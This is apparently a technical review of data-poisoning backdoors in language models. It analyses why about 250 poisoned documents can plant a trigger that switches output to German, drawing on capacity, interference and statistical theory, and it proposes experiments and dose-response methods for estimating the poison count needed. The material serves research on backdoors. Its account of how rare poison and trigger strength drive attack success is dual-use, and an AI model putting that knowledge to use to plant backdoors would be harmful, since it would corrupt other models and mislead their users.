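With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be about 3.2 times stronger, compared with ten times for the linear classifier. A lazily trained neuron gets almost no benefit from the quadratic term, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the trigger. The main derivation sets *u* to the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained *u* along with everything else, it reached between 64 and 95 percent of the maximum alignment, so the simplification seems reasonable for this model.

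Their most striking experimental result comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At a poison rate of 1 percent and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 without it. Feature learning may not account for the whole gap, because the feature-learning model also classified clean digits more accurately (0.97 against 0.85), although the theory predicts nearly equal clean accuracy. On synthetic data at the same rate and strength, both models had an attack success rate of 0.08. A gap appeared with stronger triggers, reaching 0.70 with feature learning against 0.33 without it at a strength of 5. The poison rates in these experiments ran from 1 to 36 percent, thousands of times higher than in the pretraining series.

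### Why the theory still implies a rate rule

Seddik and Seddik's formulas do not support presenting their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count in language models. The argument and figures that follow are a reading of the formulas, not claims that Seddik and Seddik make. With feature learning, success depends on the product πα⁴. If the trigger stays the same, α is constant, so keeping the product constant requires a constant poisoning rate π rather than a constant count.

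Suppose the training data grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, so the poisoned fraction π falls to a twentieth of its original value. To compensate, the trigger must be 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times stronger with feature learning, or 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times stronger in lazy training. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger as their models and datasets grew.

Dilution greatly reduces a trigger's success rate if the trigger stays the same. In the setting that Seddik and Seddik use to illustrate the theory, where a clean model is about 93 percent accurate, a twentyfold dilution would reduce a trigger's success rate from 90 percent to about 16 percent. Feature learning allows the attacker to start with a weaker trigger, but the drop is the same with or without it because π enters both formulas in the same way.

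This analysis could not have produced the count rule, because the theory averages over an unlimited supply of data. The theory depends only on the poisoned fraction, so 250 poisoned documents in a million are equivalent to 250,000 in a billion. A theory of the count rule would have to model training step by step, tracking what each poisoned document adds and what the clean documents in between remove.

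The theory could fit the pretraining results if the trigger's strength depends on how far it shifts the network's internal representation, relative to the ordinary variation there. If larger models represent the same nonsense words more distinctly, this strength could grow with model size, and an increase by a factor of about two would be enough to offset a twentyfold dilution. Researchers could test this by measuring the shift in models of different sizes. If the explanation is right, the count rule should also fail when model size is fixed and only the clean data grows, unless longer training also makes the trigger's representation more distinct.

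### Observations that would separate the two

Souly and colleagues drew their carrier text from a broad collection, so it is hard to find a test prompt unlike anything in the poison. The test suggested earlier avoids this problem by using only legal prose in the poison. The experimenter would learn more by trying the trigger in new legal documents, news reports and computer code as well as recipes, because a network that relies on stored exceptions should switch less often as the prompts become less similar to the nearest poisoned document.

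Failure of the trigger on recipes would not be enough to show that the network memorized the poisoned examples. It could instead have learned a narrower rule, because "the trigger in a legal document" predicts German in this training set just as reliably as the trigger alone. The pattern of failures would help distinguish the two. If the network stored exceptions, success on new legal documents should vary with how closely they resemble the poisoned ones, whereas the narrower rule should produce uniformly high success on legal text and a sharp drop outside it.

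**Repeated and varied poison.** An experimenter can keep the total at 250 poisoned documents and vary how many are distinct, from 250 copies of one document, through 25 copies each of ten, to 250 different documents. Both explanations predict that a single repeated document will transfer poorly. A shortcut learner would transfer poorly because every phrase in that document predicts German equally well, so training does not favor the trigger over the other phrases. The intermediate case is more useful for distinguishing the explanations. Ten varied documents may be enough to show that only the trigger is common to all of them, and after that an extra copy should help a shortcut learner almost as much as a new document. A network that stores exceptions should keep benefiting from new documents, because each one covers prompts that the others do not resemble.

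Another test is to remove the trigger from a repeated document. The table gives the predictions for a model trained on 25 copies of each of ten documents.

| Test prompt | Stored exceptions | Shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier text from the poison, with the trigger | German | German |
| The same carrier text, without the trigger | Often German | English |
| New carrier text, with the trigger | German less often | German |

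The closest evidence in *Hubble* concerns facts, not backdoors. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, then tested whether the models could supply personal details from a name alone. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model did better with paraphrases than with exact copies, as we would expect if variety helps a network separate a fact from its wording.

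In the same study, models trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the original versions. In another test, models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. Varied training data therefore does not guarantee that a network will learn something general, so the poisoning experiment needs to measure transfer directly.

If Seddik and Seddik's theory applies, doubling the trigger's strength should reduce the required poison rate to a quarter in lazy training and to a sixteenth with feature learning. If the network instead memorizes the poisoned documents, further strength should make little difference once the trigger is distinct enough for the network to distinguish them from clean ones.

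Trigger strength has no obvious unit in text, but a network converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. In a laboratory model, an experimenter could multiply the numbers for the trigger's tokens by a chosen factor, during both training and testing, and measure N50 at each setting. The factors should stay moderate because *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) found in an analysis of simple classifiers that attack success peaks at a certain trigger strength and then declines.

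A trigger's effectiveness depends on its direction as well as its size. That analysis found triggers most effective in the direction where clean data varies least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although they state the opposite when they describe it in words. Comparisons of trigger strength therefore have to keep the direction fixed, or a trigger that points where clean data varies less will look stronger than it is.

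## Why clean data does not prevent it: spare capacity or low interference

Whether the backdoor is a stored exception or a shortcut feature, it has to survive training that consists almost entirely of other text. The largest model in the main pretraining series was trained on about 620,000 clean documents for each of the 250 poisoned ones, assuming documents were of similar length. Either the network had spare capacity for the backdoor alongside everything else it learned, or training on the clean documents barely changed the weights that produce it.

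### When a backdoor is possible at all

Manoj and Blum turned the idea of room into a definition. They consider a learner that sorts inputs into two classes. A true rule *h* labels the clean inputs, and the learner chooses a classifier from a fixed set, such as all the flat boundaries in some space. The learner can memorize *k* irrelevant sets of inputs on top of *h* if, for each of the 2^*k* ways of labelling those sets, some available classifier

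- gives every set its assigned label, and
- agrees with *h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest such *k*. For backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that a permitted trigger could produce, such as all inputs of one class with the trigger added.

They prove that if this capacity is at least one, some trigger and some finite number of poisoned examples will plant a backdoor, no matter how many clean examples the learner has. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor is possible under their definition, which requires a classifier that fits all the training data, including the poisoned examples.

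In their linear example, the inputs have *d* dimensions, clean inputs occupy only *s* of them, and the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. With 1,000 dimensions and clean data in 900, an attacker could plant at least 100 separate backdoors, because the classifier's weights in the other 100 dimensions don't affect its output on clean data.

If the clean inputs instead fill a solid convex region, and the boundary has to pass through the origin, the capacity is zero in any number of dimensions, even for a very large classifier. Any other boundary would disagree with the true one on a wedge of the region that contains clean inputs.

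In another of their examples, a more complicated clean task leaves less room for exceptions. The inputs are points on a line, the true label changes *s* times along it, and the learner can represent up to *d* changes. An exception at a single point takes two changes, one on each side, so the capacity is at least (*d* − *s*)/2, rounded down. With *d* = 10, that guarantees room for four exceptions when *s* = 2 but for none when *s* = 9.

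These results establish when a backdoor is possible, which is a different matter from how many poisoned examples it takes. The number that Manoj and Blum prove sufficient is proportional to

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where 1 − ε is the attack success rate, δ is the probability of failure, and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data does not appear, which is why their result is a count rule. But memorization capacity does not appear either. A learner with room for one backdoor and a learner with room for a million get the same guarantee if their VC dimensions match.

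The number of poisoned examples in the guarantee grows with model size, because the VC dimension of a linear classifier grows with *d*. For a network with billions of weights, it would be far above 250. But the formula gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum, so it doesn't imply that larger models need more poison. Manoj and Blum have proved that a backdoor needs some spare capacity, but the claim that extra capacity reduces the number of poisoned examples needed requires other evidence.

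### Counting the bits

One way to check whether a network ran out of room is to compare the information in the poison with the information the network can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must be memorization. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

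At the 17.6 bits of a random token, the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contain at most about 7.4 million bits. A model with 600 million parameters could hold about 2.2 billion bits at the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, and the poison would fill 0.34 percent of that. For 13 billion parameters, the share is 0.016 percent. (These percentages, and those in the table, are calculations from published figures; none of the papers reports them.)

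Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2 bits per parameter for facts a model had seen 1,000 times and 1 bit for facts it had seen 100 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer models that memorized random labels.

| Capacity estimate | Bits per parameter | Poison as a share of capacity, 600M | Poison as a share of capacity, 13B |
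|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 0.34% | 0.016% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 0.62% | 0.028% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 1.2% | 0.057% |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 1.6% | 0.072% |

The models saw each poisoned document only once. If capacity kept halving with every tenfold drop in exposures, a model would store 0.25 bits per parameter after a single exposure, and the poison would fill about 5 percent of the smallest model's capacity. That extrapolation is a guess, but even if it holds, the smallest model would have had plenty of room.

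The figure of 7.4 million bits is also too high, because it treats ordinary English carrier text as if it were random. The random tokens alone come to about 2.9 million bits. More importantly, the network has to learn only that any token may follow the trigger, not the gibberish itself. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, among other models, through a small adapter on sequences of random tokens. With the largest dataset, the model did not memorize a single sequence within 16,000 steps, but it did learn what random sequences are like in general. The number of bits needed to encode an unseen sequence fell from 1,068 to about 840, where the minimum is 704.

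So the networks had enough total capacity to store the backdoor, but they did not necessarily have unused capacity, because the clean text alone contains far more information than they can memorize. At 20 tokens per parameter, and assuming that each token carries about 3 bits that general patterns of language do not predict, the clean data contain 60 such bits per parameter, while the networks can store only 3.6 bits per parameter. If capacity matters, it must be because the backdoor takes up capacity that the network could have used for something in the clean text.

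Morris and colleagues observed a related effect with real text. Once the data exceeded the models' capacity, the models memorized less about each example and relied more on general patterns. The researchers mention a theory that a full model has to share information between examples. If so, crowding would favour a backdoor stored as one rule shared by 250 documents over one stored as 250 exceptions.

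The comparison is also relevant to how to count the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 to 1.5 times less than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, although it used only 8.8 percent of them at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 21 tokens per total parameter is therefore more informative about how crowded the model is than its ratio of 670 tokens per parameter in use.

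### Whether a crowded network needs more poison

Song and Ye provide some evidence that crowding slows learning well before a network is full. They trained small models on random labels until accuracy reached 99 percent. The number of passes through the data depended almost entirely on *f*, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill:

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11*f*), for *f* between about 0.02 and 0.51.

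At *f* = 0.1 this gives 37 passes, and at *f* = 0.5 about 3,100. It could also explain why larger models memorize faster, as Nguyen and colleagues and others have found, since the same data fill a smaller fraction of a larger model. However, Song and Ye measured how long a model took to memorize a whole dataset. They did not test how long a nearly full model takes to learn one small extra thing, which we would need to know for poisoning.

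A simple model of competition shows what could happen. Suppose a network has room for *W* patterns and keeps the ones that occur most often in training. Suppose also that pattern frequencies have a long tail, with the *k*-th most common pattern having a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. The rarest pattern that the network keeps then has a frequency proportional to 1/*W*, and in *C* clean documents it occurs a number of times proportional to *C*/*W*. A backdoor has to occur at least that often to win a place, so

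N50 ∝ *C*/*W*.

If the room *W* is proportional to the number of parameters, training every model on 20 tokens per parameter keeps *C*/*W*, and therefore N50, constant. The main pretraining series would then look exactly like a count rule, even though a rate rule held at any fixed model size.

The available evidence contradicts this strict version. Under it, N50 should have quadrupled when Souly and colleagues quadrupled the clean data at a fixed model size, but their results are consistent with an increase of at most 2.5 times. A milder form of competition, in which networks partially retain rare patterns, could still occur. *Hubble* provides some support for this, since it found that a fixed number of copies left a weaker memory when the corpus was larger.

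### How a clean example can weaken a backdoor

The low-interference explanation starts from a single training step. The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one number for each weight, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training on a clean example *c* with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇*L*_c. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on a poisoned example *p* by

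Δ*L*_p ≈ −η ∇*L*_p · ∇*L*_c.

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is zero, the clean step does not change the backdoor. If it is negative, the step raises the poison's loss and weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step strengthens it. With two weights and gradients of (3, 1) and (−2, 4), the inner product is −6 + 4 = −2, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the poison's loss by 0.02. With gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 5), the inner product is zero, so the clean example has no effect on the backdoor, however large its own error.

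The count rule depends on the average overlap over all the clean documents. For the backdoor to make progress in the 13-billion-parameter model, the average clean document had to undo less than about 1/620,000 of a poisoned document's effect. In the 600-million-parameter model, which had about 29,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, the limit was about 1/29,000. So the average overlap must either have been negligible in all the models or have shrunk as the models grew.

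We might expect a small overlap when the trigger is a nonsense phrase, because a language model has separate input weights for each token in its vocabulary, and a document gives no gradient to the input weights of tokens it does not contain. But the separation is incomplete. Models usually split unfamiliar words into pieces that also occur in ordinary words, and training on any English document makes the model slightly less likely to output German words in similar contexts. Overlaps can also be positive. A clean German web page helps the model write German, which is part of the backdoor's behavior. If positive overlaps outweighed negative ones, adding clean data would strengthen a backdoor, as it did in some of the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

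Clean data measurably interfered with a backdoor in at least one language model. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until its German backdoor worked nearly every time, then continued with clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million documents, and the success rate slowly declined. Interference may not account for all of that decline, because many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which can weaken a backdoor whatever the clean text contains.

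### When a single poisoned example is enough

In a linear classifier, one poisoned example can plant a backdoor, and the proof shows exactly where clean data come in. The classifier has a list of weights *w*, and it assigns an input *x* to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of *w*·*x*. Training minimizes

½|*w*|² + κ × Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ *w*·*x*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the label of example *i* and κ sets how much errors count relative to keeping the weights small. An example stops contributing to the sum once its score, *y*ᵢ *w*·*x*ᵢ, reaches 1.

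Let the poisoned example have length *r* and label +1. The *n* clean examples each have length at most *R*, and the cosine of the angle between any of them and the poisoned example is at most τ in absolute value.

1. At the minimum, *w* is κ times a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. The weightings lie between 0 and 1, and any example with a score below 1 has a weighting of exactly 1.
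2. Suppose the poisoned example has a score below 1. It then adds κ*r*² to its own score.
3. Each clean example can lower that score by at most κτ*Rr*, so together they lower it by at most κ*n*τ*Rr*.
4. The score is therefore at least κ(*r*² − *n*τ*Rr*). If this is 1 or more, it contradicts the supposition, so the classifier must fit the poisoned example.

Solving for *r* gives the condition

*r* ≥ ½(*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/κ)).

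At test time, adding a large enough multiple of the poisoned example to any input will move it to class +1.

The quantity τ*Rr* in step 3 is a limit on gradient overlap. For an example with a score below 1, the gradient is the example multiplied by −κ*y*ᵢ, so the inner product of two gradients depends on the inner product of the two examples. If the clean data do not use the poison's direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes *r* ≥ 1/√κ. The condition then no longer depends on the amount of clean data, which makes it a count rule with a count of one.

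With any overlap, the guarantee requires a longer poisoned example as clean data accumulate. For *R* = κ = 1 and τ = 0.05, the required length rises from 50 with 1,000 clean examples to 1,000 with 20,000 clean examples. In an unused direction, the required length is 1 in both cases.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poison as strongly as possible. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of *n*. With a typical cosine of 0.01, as expected for a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, the required length rises only from about 1.2 to 1.9. Low interference can therefore come from overlaps that cancel as well as from directions absent from the clean data.

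A similar but more complicated condition holds for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes wide layers and weights that stay close to their starting values, as in lazy training. But a language model's internal representations change during training, so an overlap that is small at the start may not stay small.

In both proofs, the single poisoned example succeeds because its input vector is long enough to outweigh the clean data. A poisoned document cannot be scaled up this way because its text passes through the same input weights as any other text. This may be why language models need many poisoned documents, while a linear classifier can need only one.

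### Rare poison in statistical theory

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* analyzes a broader range of learning methods and identifies three factors that affect a backdoor's success: the poison rate ρ, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. The error on triggered inputs is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the learner's ordinary error on the mixed training distribution, divided by ρ. The second also grows as ρ falls, and it depends on how often clean inputs lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction.

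In a direction that clean data never use, the second term is zero, so the bound is the ordinary error divided by ρ. For *P* poisoned examples among a growing total of *n*, ρ = *P*/*n*, and the bound is the ordinary error times *n*/*P*.

- If the ordinary error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, as in some simple models, *n* cancels. The bound then depends only on *P*, which is a count rule.
- If the ordinary error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, the bound is proportional to √*n*/*P*, and *P* has to grow as √*n* to keep the same guarantee.

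This extrapolates from the bound. The paper assumes a fixed poison rate in its theorems about successful triggers and leaves open when a backdoor can succeed as the rate approaches zero. It conjectures that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm. The calculation is consistent with that conjecture, because an unused direction gives a count rule only for a learner that improves quickly enough.

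Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, studied the reverse kind of interference, the effect of poison on clean predictions. They hypothesized that an effective backdoor attack is one in which adding the poisoned data hardly changes the model's predictions on the original data, provided the two datasets are far apart. They derived this hypothesis from kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples, and supported it with experiments on image classifiers.

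A poisoned model's normal behavior on clean inputs is only weak evidence that distant clean data do not interfere with the poison. For a single pair of examples, interference is symmetric, since ∇*L*_p · ∇*L*_c is the same in either order. But clean documents far outnumber poisoned ones. An overlap too small for 250 poisoned documents to have any visible effect on clean text could still add up over 155 million clean documents and erase the backdoor.

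### Where the explanations merge and where they part

The spare-capacity and low-interference explanations coincide when clean inputs leave a direction unused. Each such direction adds spare capacity, and a trigger that lies along it has no overlap with the clean examples.

Capacity and interference are also linked in networks that store many separate facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) begins with a counting limit: if each of *W* weights holds *b* bits, storing *F* facts with *V* possible answers each requires

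*bW* ≥ *F* log₂ *V*.

The bit count above is a limit of this kind. Before a network reaches it, facts can start to disturb one another. In the simplest associative memory, each fact pairs a key *k*ᵢ with a value *v*ᵢ, and the weights are the sum of all the pairs. Looking up key *j* returns

*v*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ·*k*ⱼ) + Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ), summed over every other fact *i*.

The first part is the right answer, and the rest is cross-talk. With random keys in 1,000 dimensions, ten other facts produce cross-talk about a tenth as strong as the answer, and 1,000 other facts produce cross-talk about as strong as the answer. Such a memory is full when it has too much interference. *MLPs are Hebbians* found that a bound based on cross-talk closely tracked how reliably a constructed network layer could recall facts, including when the keys came from inside Qwen3-0.6B.

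The same formula shows how the explanations differ, since spare capacity depends on the total load of the clean data while interference depends on what those data contain. Facts whose keys are perpendicular to the trigger's key add nothing to its cross-talk, however much capacity they use. A counterexample has almost the same key as the trigger but a different value, so it interferes heavily with the trigger while using very little capacity.

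An experimenter could vary capacity demand and interference separately in the German backdoor experiment, with the model and the number of documents fixed. In one corpus, they would replace some ordinary documents with random strings that share no tokens with the trigger, which gives the network more to memorize but nothing that bears on the trigger. In another, they would replace the same number of documents with near-trigger text, which bears on the trigger but adds little to memorize. The random strings should raise N50 more if competition for capacity limits the backdoor, and the near-trigger text should raise it more if interference does. Random strings are very hard to predict, so they also produce large gradients, which might themselves disturb the backdoor. The experimenter should therefore measure the average inner product with the poison's gradient in both corpora, to check whether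 the random strings did more than use capacity.

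## Turning the explanations into numerical predictions and measuring them

Predicting how far N50 should move in an experiment, not just in which direction, requires a model. The model below is deliberately simple and doesn't come from any of the published papers, but it shows how the count rule and the rate rule can follow from the same arithmetic.

### A backdoor that depends on one weight

Suppose the planted behaviour depends on a single weight *w*, which starts at zero. Each of *N* poisoned examples activates this weight with strength *a* and has a target output of 1, meaning the full planted behaviour. Clean example *i* activates the weight by a small amount *x*ᵢ and has a target of 0. There is also a penalty *L* on moving the weight away from zero. Training then minimizes

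*N*(1 − *aw*)² + *Ew*² + *Lw*²,

where *E* = Σ *x*ᵢ² is the total squared activity of the clean data along the trigger's direction.

1. At the minimum the slope is zero, so *Na*(1 − *aw*) = (*E* + *L*)*w*.
2. Solving for the weight gives *w* = *Na* / (*Na*² + *E* + *L*).
3. A triggered test prompt activates the weight by *a*, so the output is *aw* = *Na*² / (*Na*² + *E* + *L*).

The output reaches one half when *Na*² = *E* + *L*, which gives

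N50 = (*E* + *L*) / *a*².

If clean text never activates the weight, *E* is zero and N50 is *L*/*a*² for any amount of clean data, which is the count rule. If every clean document adds a little to *E*, *E* grows with the data until it becomes much larger than *L*, and N50 then follows the rate rule. The table uses *a* = 1 and *L* = 100.

| Clean documents | N50 if *E* = 0 | N50 if each clean document adds one millionth to *E* |
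|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 110 |
| 100 million | 100 | 200 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,100 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 10,100 |

N50 in the last column rises tenfold between 10 million and 1 billion documents, an average exponent of 0.5. The exponent at any point is *E*/(*E* + *L*), which rises from 0.09 to 0.91 over that range, so a team that measured only the early part would report a count rule.

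The last column is also close to the most interference that is consistent with the main pretraining series. In that series, the threshold rose at most from 100 to 250 poisoned documents while the clean data grew from about 7 million to 155 million documents of average length. Fitting the formula to those two extremes gives *L* ≈ 93 and an increase of about one millionth of a poisoned document per clean document. At 33 trillion tokens, or about 20 billion documents, N50 would then be about 20,000. A power law through the same two points gives about 1,000. Both figures ignore the growth in model size, so neither is a forecast, but they show how much an extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve.

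### What the symbols stand for

*E* represents interference, which is close to zero under the low-interference explanation. The strength *a* represents how distinctly the network registers the trigger. Under the shortcut-feature explanation, the network learns a feature for the trigger, which would raise *a*. Doubling *a* cuts N50 to a quarter of its value.

*L* corresponds less closely to spare capacity. It is the penalty for moving the weight at all, which should be higher in a crowded network, where the same weight also helps to predict other text.

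Memorization has no symbol because it contradicts the premise that all the poisoned documents train the same weight. If each document had its own weight, the output on that document's carrier text would be *a*²/(*a*² + *E* + *L*), however many poisoned documents there were. Adding documents would increase the output on a new prompt only by making it more likely that one of them resembled the prompt.

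Three published models contain the same ratio and differ in what grows with the data:

- Clarke and colleagues use two weights, one for the trigger and one for the task. With unlimited contrast data, their formula reduces to *Ns*²/(*Ns*² + λ), where *s* is the trigger's strength and λ the penalty. This is the one-weight formula with *E* = 0, so it gives a count rule.
- In the lazy-training model of Seddik and Seddik, the backdoor's strength depends on *e*/(*e* + 2), where *e* is the poisoned fraction of one class times *A*², the squared size of the trigger relative to ordinary variation. With *N* poisoned examples among *n* in two equal classes, this becomes *NA*²/(*NA*² + *n*). Each training example in effect adds 1 to *E*, which is where that theory's rate rule comes from.
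- The model that Halder and colleagues use for general damage splits into one such ratio for each dimension of the data. They apply the penalty to the average over examples, so the total penalty grows with the dataset. That alone would produce a rate rule, even with *E* = 0.

The last case matters for language models. The weights shrink slightly at each step, and this adds up over a longer run, so *L* may not stay fixed as the data grow.

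The one-weight model has no capacity limit, since its weight is always available, and no way to store exceptions separately. Its minimum is also the same whether the poison comes first or last. But the German backdoor in Pythia faded when clean training followed the poison, so describing that decline requires a model of forgetting.

### What each explanation predicts

The formula gives numerical predictions for some experiments. A counterexample activates the weight as strongly as a poisoned document does, so it adds *a*² to *E* and raises N50 by one. A near-trigger document that activates the weight *r* times as strongly as the trigger raises N50 by *r*², so text that doesn't activate the weight has no effect. A thousand near-trigger documents would add 250 to N50 if *r* is 0.5, but only 10 if *r* is 0.1.

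The table gives the change in N50 that each of the four explanations predicts. The first two explain what the network learns, and the last two explain why clean data does not prevent it. A dagger marks cells where both explanations in a pair make the same prediction, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

| Change to the experiment | Memorization | Shortcut feature | Spare capacity | Low interference |
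|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, same data | Falls † | Falls † | Falls until there is ample room † | Falls if overlaps shrink with width † |
| More ordinary data, same width | Rises slowly | Little change | Rises | Little change, unless the new text overlaps with the trigger |
| Counterexamples | Little change | Rises sharply | Little change | Rises by about one per counterexample |
| Near-trigger text | Little change † | Little change † | Little change | Rises with its amount and its similarity to the trigger |
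| Unrelated dilution | Rises slowly | Little change | Rises if the text is hard to learn | Little change |
| Contrast data | Little change | Falls | Little change † | Little change † |
| A few poisoned documents repeated, instead of many different ones | Rises | Little change after the first several | Little change † | Little change † |

The explanations all predict a fall when the model is widened, so the direction of the change can't distinguish between them. The size of the fall might, but it also depends on how the experimenter sets the initial weights and learning rates at each width. Adding ordinary web text is a more useful experiment, but the results are hard to interpret because the added text both gives the model more to learn and creates more chances of overlap.

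Counterexamples and dilution with unrelated data distinguish between the explanations on both questions, but in each case the shortcut-feature and low-interference explanations predict similar results, so one outcome can support both. In the Llama fine-tuning experiment, for instance, N50 barely rose as the amount of ordinary instruction data grew a hundredfold. This counts against strong forms of memorization and of competition for capacity, but it doesn't show how much a shortcut and the lack of overlap each contributed.

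The predictions in the memorization column are the least certain, because the looser kind of memorization described earlier can look much like a shortcut. They are most reliable for test prompts unlike any poisoned document.

### Estimating N50

The output of the one-weight model is not a success rate. If a network switches to German only when the output passes a threshold θ, the switch takes θ/(1 − θ) times N50 poisoned documents. That factor cancels in the ratio between two conditions with the same threshold, so the ratio of their N50s is a safer test of the model than either N50 alone.

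The formula also rises too gradually. Its output goes from 10 to 90 percent over an 81-fold range of poison counts, whereas the LoRA backdoor described earlier went from about 50 percent success at 19 examples to over 90 percent at 23. A better curve for fitting measurements is the log-logistic one that toxicologists use for doses of a chemical:

ASR = *M* / (1 + (*K*/*N*)^*b*).

*M* is the ceiling, *K* is the count that gives half the ceiling, and *b* is the steepness. If the ceiling is near 100 percent, the LoRA figures imply a *b* of at least about 11.

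The ceiling affects what "50 percent" means. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* distinguishes a relative midpoint, halfway between a curve's lower and upper limits, from an absolute one, at 0.5 on the full scale from 0 to 1, and describes the absolute version as usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes. N50 is an absolute midpoint. It is 1.5 times *K* when the ceiling is 60 percent and the steepness is 4, and it doesn't exist when the ceiling is below 50 percent. Researchers should therefore report the ceiling too, because otherwise a change in the backdoor's maximum success rate will look like a change in how much poison it needs.

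The three poison counts in the main pretraining series were too far apart to locate N50. *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints* describes a guideline for testing whether chemicals kill cells. The guideline uses eight doses, each 1.47 times the last, centred on the best prior estimate of the midpoint. Each dose gets a tenth of the measurements and an untreated control gets a fifth. For an expected N50 of 100, the same design would use 26, 38, 56, 82, 121, 178, 262 and 385 poisoned documents, plus runs with none.

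A curve as steep as the LoRA one can climb from 10 to 90 percent between two neighbouring counts on that scale, so a second round with closer spacing may be necessary. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026) point out in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs* that mathematically optimal designs usually depend on the values the experiment is meant to find. Such designs also often use only a few distinct doses, which would make it hard to notice if the assumed curve had the wrong shape.

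**Repeating runs.** Near a threshold, training runs can split into successes and failures with little in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They reset the last layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 80 different random starting points and trained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all the runs scored about 25 percent or better. The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, so a smoother measure would not have removed it.

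An average success rate of 50 percent can therefore mean that every run has a 50 percent success rate, or that half the runs reach 100 percent and the rest fail. Reporting both the share of successful runs and the success rate within them distinguishes these cases. Averages over a few runs are unreliable. In nominally the same setting, with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, Clarke and colleagues obtained average peak success rates of 21, 10 and 3 percent in three sets of two or three runs.

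### How precise the estimate has to be

If N50 grows as a power of the amount of clean data, a small exponent means that N50 changes little even when the amount of clean data varies widely. The table gives the factor by which N50 rises.

| Exponent | 4 times the data | 20 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
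| 1 (rate rule) | 4 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

If N50 scales with the amount of data to the power 0.1, a hundredfold increase in data raises N50 by a factor of only 1.6. An increase that small could fall entirely between tests at 100 and 250 documents and go undetected.

A rough calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect such a shift. Suppose each run either installs the backdoor or fails, and *m* runs use a count near the midpoint. The standard error of the natural logarithm of N50 is then about 2/(*b*√*m*), where *b* now describes how steeply the share of successful runs rises. A factor of 1.6 is a difference of 0.46 in the logarithm. The table gives the number of runs required at each end of the data range for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

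| Range of counts over which successes rise from 10 to 90 percent | Steepness *b* | Runs at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.5 | 3 |
| 3-fold | 4 | 19 |
| 9-fold | 2 | 74 |

These totals leave out the runs used to find the midpoint. Three seeds per setting, a common choice, are enough only for the steepest curve. Few teams could afford 19 large pretraining runs for a single point, so precise estimates of the exponent will probably have to come from small models.

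### Controls

Test prompts should use carrier text that was not in the training data, some similar to the poisoned documents and some very different. The number of prompts limits precision. Clarke and colleagues scored 50 responses per condition in their German experiment, so a measured rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, not counting variation between seeds.

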